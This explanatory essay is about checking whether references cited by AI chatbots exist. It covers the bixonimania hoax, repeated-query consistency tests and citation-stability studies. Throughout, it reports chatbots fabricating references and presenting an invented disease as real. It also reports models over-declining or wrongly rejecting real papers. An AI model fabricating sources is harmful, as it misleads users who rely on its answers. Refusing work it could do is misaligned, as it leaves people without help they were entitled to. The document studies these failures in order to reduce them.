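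A fake paper can also have a genuine record because someone uploaded it. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, the first of which listed a fictional researcher as its author. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers stated that it was made up.

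By April 2024, chatbots were describing bixonimania as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, citing a report in Nature, quotes Microsoft's Copilot calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these replies answered questions that named bixonimania, and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested common conditions, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out.

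She designed the project to show how text from the web enters training data. But the chatbots replied within a few months of the posts, so they may well have found the material through live search. It's also unclear whether the preprints or the blog posts had more influence.

The preprints existed, as did the papers credited to Elena Vasquez on Zenodo, so a model that said they existed would have been right, even though the disease and the lead author were invented. Reading the preprints would have exposed the hoax, which checking for a record couldn't have done. The preprint server has since removed both, so a search there would now miss two documents that did exist.

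Fakes can also accumulate records, such as citations. Osmanovic Thunström says that a peer-reviewed journal cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes this made chatbots more confident that it was real. She gives no measurements, but the risk is plausible because ChatGPT confirmed Tay's ghost reference from a single page that cited it.

A checker therefore needs to find the document itself and ask whether two records come from independent sources. In the NeurIPS example, the two matches gave odds of about 800 to one because each counted as separate evidence. If one index had copied its record from the other, the two matches would count as one, and the odds would fall to about nine to one.

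## Asking for details and comparing repeated answers

A model can answer that a paper exists without having learned anything about it. It can name the paper's authors only by recalling them or guessing, and guesses tend to change between attempts. When nobody can look up a reference, asking for its details several times and comparing the answers may therefore reveal more than asking whether it is real.

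In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test. They borrowed it from advice that police should question witnesses separately and ask what the suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun.

### Direct and indirect queries

Agrawal and colleagues tested six models from 2022 and 2023: GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model wrote five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics. The researchers searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it invented if the search found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

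Each model then assessed its own titles without search. In direct queries, it was asked whether a title exists. One version contained only that question, another included a statement that a language model wrote the reference, and a third also included other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the score was the share of answers containing "yes".

An indirect query asks who wrote the work. The model answers three times in separate sessions, then compares the answers in pairs and estimates how far the names overlap. The score is the average overlap:

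score = (o₁₂ + o₁₃ + o₂₃) ÷ 3

Here o₁₂ is the overlap between answers 1 and 2, from 0 to 1. An answer that isn't a list of authors counts as having no overlap with the others.

One example is the invented title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". Asked directly, the model said "yes" both times. Asked for the authors, it gave these lists:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
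- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears twice, so the score is 0 and the test correctly rejects the title. But the test could easily have been wrong, because Rao and Yehudayoff wrote a real textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*. If the model had named them every time, the score would have been 1.

In GPT-4, the indirect query separated real from invented titles with an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.887 for the simplest direct query. In ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect query did better than any direct query. Averaging the direct and indirect scores worked best in every model, although no method worked well in GPT-3 or the smaller Llama 2 models.

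An AUC doesn't show which errors a test makes. Agrawal and colleagues also published the indirect scores of 30 randomly chosen real titles and 30 invented ones for each of two models. Counting a score above 0.5 as acceptance gives the following results.

| Model | Real titles accepted | Invented titles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| ChatGPT | 16 of 30 (53%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

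Both models' sensitivity (d′) is about 2, which is good, but the test is much more likely to reject a real document than to confirm an invented one. The samples are small and a few labels are doubtful. For example, one GPT-4 title labeled as invented, *Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy*, is identical to the closest real title the researchers found.

### Asking for a verdict again and again

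Nobody seems to have rerun this comparison on recent models, but there is some newer evidence on direct questions. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about the same 150 references three times, and it changed its verdict on about one of them. It also wrongly flagged about 53% of the real papers in every run. A consistent verdict from this model therefore doesn't show that the verdict is right, and asking it ten times would add almost nothing to asking once.

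Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, with online search switched on. On average, the models correctly judged 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. The models that Kim and colleagues tested did far better on a similar task, so something other than poor memory probably contributed to the low scores, such as answers that the researchers' software couldn't read.

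### When the model repeats a wrong answer

The indirect score measures how concentrated a model's answers are. Suppose a model gives author list 1 with probability p₁, list 2 with probability p₂, and so on. Ignoring partial overlaps, the chance that two independent answers match is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model is asked twice, independently, who wrote a paper, the probability that it gives the same author list both times is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible list. If the model chooses evenly among ten plausible lists, the sum is 0.1. If it gives one list 90% of the time, the sum is at least 0.81. The formula doesn't depend on whether the list is right. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of the sum, but it doesn't help with an invented title that strongly suggests one author.

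GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When Agrawal and colleagues asked the model who wrote it, all three answers named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Repeated questioning is weakest against these "title drift" fabrications, described earlier, because the model's answers can draw on a real book with a similar title.

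Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat when answering trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 more answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning. A check based on how much the answers varied had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. That drop is nearly inevitable, because the definition selects errors where the answers don't vary in meaning.

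More worryingly, they found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If the same holds for references, repeated questioning will miss a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

In seven of eight comparisons, asking a model directly whether its answer was true detected self-consistent errors better than checking whether its repeated answers varied, though the AUCs were only 0.53 to 0.75. This may help explain why Agrawal and colleagues got their best results by combining direct and indirect queries, since the two don't always fail on the same titles.

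### When the model can't place a real work

GPT-4's answers about *Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization*, a real paper, didn't overlap, so the paper scored 0, as did most of the invented titles. The titles that scored 1 include well-known textbooks such as *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*.

Zhong and colleagues found that failing to recall a rarely cited paper's authors is normal. Kim and colleagues ran the closest recent equivalent of an indirect query, a recall test on papers from 2024 and 2025, but they asked only once per paper and compared the answer with the true authors. If failing to name the authors had counted as a rejection, Claude Opus 4.7 would have rejected 71% of these real papers instead of 13%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have rejected 90% instead of 24%. Very recent papers are hard to recall, so the difference should be smaller for older ones.

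Requiring the full author list makes the problem worse. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, only 51.7% of the references that identified a real paper had the right authors, and most of the others had the right first author followed by invented names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 identified real papers about equally often, but Sonnet got the authors right in 28.7% of those references and Opus in 78.7%. Comparing only first authors would avoid some false rejections but make lucky guesses more likely, because one prominent name can fit many titles in a field.

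A multiple-choice question might work better for obscure papers. GPT-4o could often pick the right author list out of four when it couldn't produce the list itself. A tester could offer the cited authors alongside three other groups from the same narrow specialty. But a model would probably also pick an invented paper's cited authors if they suited the topic best, so the tester would need to try this on invented papers too.

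### References that keep coming back

A related check applies to references that a model writes. The user repeats the request and keeps only the references that recur. Xu and colleagues measured this with a stability score:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of citations)

They calculated it separately for valid and hallucinated citations, pooling a model's answers to the same request. The score can't reach 1 in practice. Even a model that listed the same 30 papers in each of four runs would score 0.75, because its 120 citations would have 30 different titles.

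Valid citations were more stable in all 13 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Share of citations hallucinated | Stability of valid citations | Stability of hallucinated citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 87% | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The models that hallucinated least also repeated their hallucinations most. One possible reason is that the errors better models still make are the ones they repeat, as Tan and colleagues found. Another is that some real works were mislabelled as hallucinations. Xu and colleagues' software was wrong about roughly 2% of the sampled citations it had marked "invalid", and a mislabelled work that a model kept citing would count as a repeated hallucination. Such works would make up a larger share of the "hallucinated"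 group for a model that invents few citations.

The measured stability of valid citations may also be too high, because the prompt for at least one field contained example papers, which models can copy. The titles that recurred most often are mostly famous, such as "NeRF" in computer graphics and "U-Net" in computer vision. But "Dato: A Task-Based Programming Model for Dataflow Accelerators" appeared 168 times, and it is hard to believe that many models had memorised it.

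Naser tested whether repeating a request could help filter out made-up citations. He gave ten models each request three times and counted how many of the titles they returned matched a real publication.

| How often the title appeared | Share that matched a real publication |
|---|---|
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In two or three of its runs | 88.9% |
| From one model only | 16.5% |
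| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |

Agreement between models is a useful signal because they seldom invent the same thing. Tan and colleagues found that when one model consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, a model from another developer consistently gave that answer too on only 9.6% of such questions. Similarly, the biomedical study gave 26 models 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, and the models' answers bore little resemblance to the published fabrications.

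Models from the same family are less independent. Naser measured the overlap between two models' titles as the number both produced divided by the number at least one produced. The overlap was 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, but between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs. Agreement between those two GPT-5 models should therefore be treated as weaker evidence that a document exists than agreement between models from different developers.

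Part of the difference in Naser's table probably comes from how the titles were worded. He compared titles as strings of text, so if a model cites the same real paper several times but words its title differently each time, each version counts as a separate title that appears once. Those versions are also less likely to match a database record. Like his text classifier, the filter would then be separating accurate titles from inaccurate ones as well as real papers from invented ones.

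### Familiarity again

These filters favour famous papers. The works that Naser could confirm had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in those fields had between 50 and 100. Half of his requests asked for important and influential papers. A reading list that keeps only what several models agree on will contain few invented papers, but a specialist will have already read most of the list.

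His percentages give the chance that a repeated title is real, but they don't measure the share of real papers that a filter keeps. More than a quarter of the titles that appeared in only one run were real, and the filter would discard them all.

Still, recalling a paper's authors is better evidence that it exists than recognising a name. Claude could recognise Andrej Karpathy without remembering what he wrote, but an indirect query requires it to connect a particular title to particular people. If a model names the cited authors without being shown them, that is a good reason to lean towards judging the paper real.

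Repetition still isn't useful for checking a reference that a user pastes in. A user could ask several models for papers on the topic and see whether the reference turns up, but most real papers wouldn't appear in the answers. Indirect queries do work for pasted references, as long as the tester removes the authors' names from the question so that the model can't copy them.

### What the checks cost

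With GPT-4, an indirect query used about 580 tokens per title, twice as many as the simplest direct query. Running every query on 1,000 GPT-4 titles cost about $74 at 2023 prices. Agrawal and colleagues called the methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and pointed out that consulting a publication index would be more accurate.

Naser's filters triple the number of requests, whether a user asks one model three times or three models once each. Asking one model repeatedly is simpler because it doesn't require several accounts or matching up different models' answers. Agreement between models protects better against an error that one model keeps repeating. Looking citations up first and using a language model for the unresolved cases is still better when a database covers the field.

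### When "I don't recognise this" is the better answer

A failed recall test rarely justifies saying that a document doesn't exist. A model could reasonably deny that a supposed Jane Austen novel exists, because it would have recalled a real one. For a conference paper with three citations, the model can accurately say that it doesn't recognise the paper, but it would be guessing if it said the paper doesn't exist.

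When a reference names its authors, a tester can hide the names, ask the model several times who wrote the work, and compare the answers. Nobody appears to have tested this version, but it would give a model grounds for three different replies.

| The model's answers about the authors | Reasonable reply |
|---|---|
| Agree with each other and with the reference | It recognises the work, though a lookup is still needed to confirm it |
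| Agree with each other but not with the reference | It associates the title with other people, so the reference may be wrong |
| Differ each time, or name nobody | It doesn't recognise the work and can't say whether it exists |

References in the top row still need a lookup, because a fabricated one that credited GPT-4's invented textbook to Hillier and Lieberman would have passed.

Saying outright that a cited document doesn't exist requires either evidence that contradicts the citation or a complete list to check it against. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of the 2021 proceedings of OSDI, a computer systems conference. Searches found nothing, so they read through the complete proceedings and confirmed that the paper wasn't there. Even this proves only that OSDI didn't publish it that year. A model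 working from memory almost never has such a complete list.

Some models already decline when they are unsure, at least when writing references. In the biomedical study, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests, saying it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, and the other 24 models declined less than 3%. Opus 4.8 therefore had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses.

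Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference half the time, but 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0%. The comparison is rough, because the models didn't all receive the same number of requests for every passage, but Opus 4.8 evidently still supplied references it couldn't recall.

Comparing repeated answers could make abstention more selective. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a rule for factual questions in which a model answers once, samples more answers, and abstains if fewer than half of them support the first. If this rule were applied to questions of authorship, the model would abstain on the communication complexity survey but not on the invented operations research textbook. It would also abstain on many real papers, as GPT-5.1 did when Kim and colleagues reminded it of its training cutoff.

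When a paper is real, a model does less harm by declining to judge whether it exists than by denying that it does, as long as the model doesn't also refuse a task it could do. A model that doesn't recognise a paper can say so, make clear that it hasn't searched, and still summarise the copy the user has pasted in.
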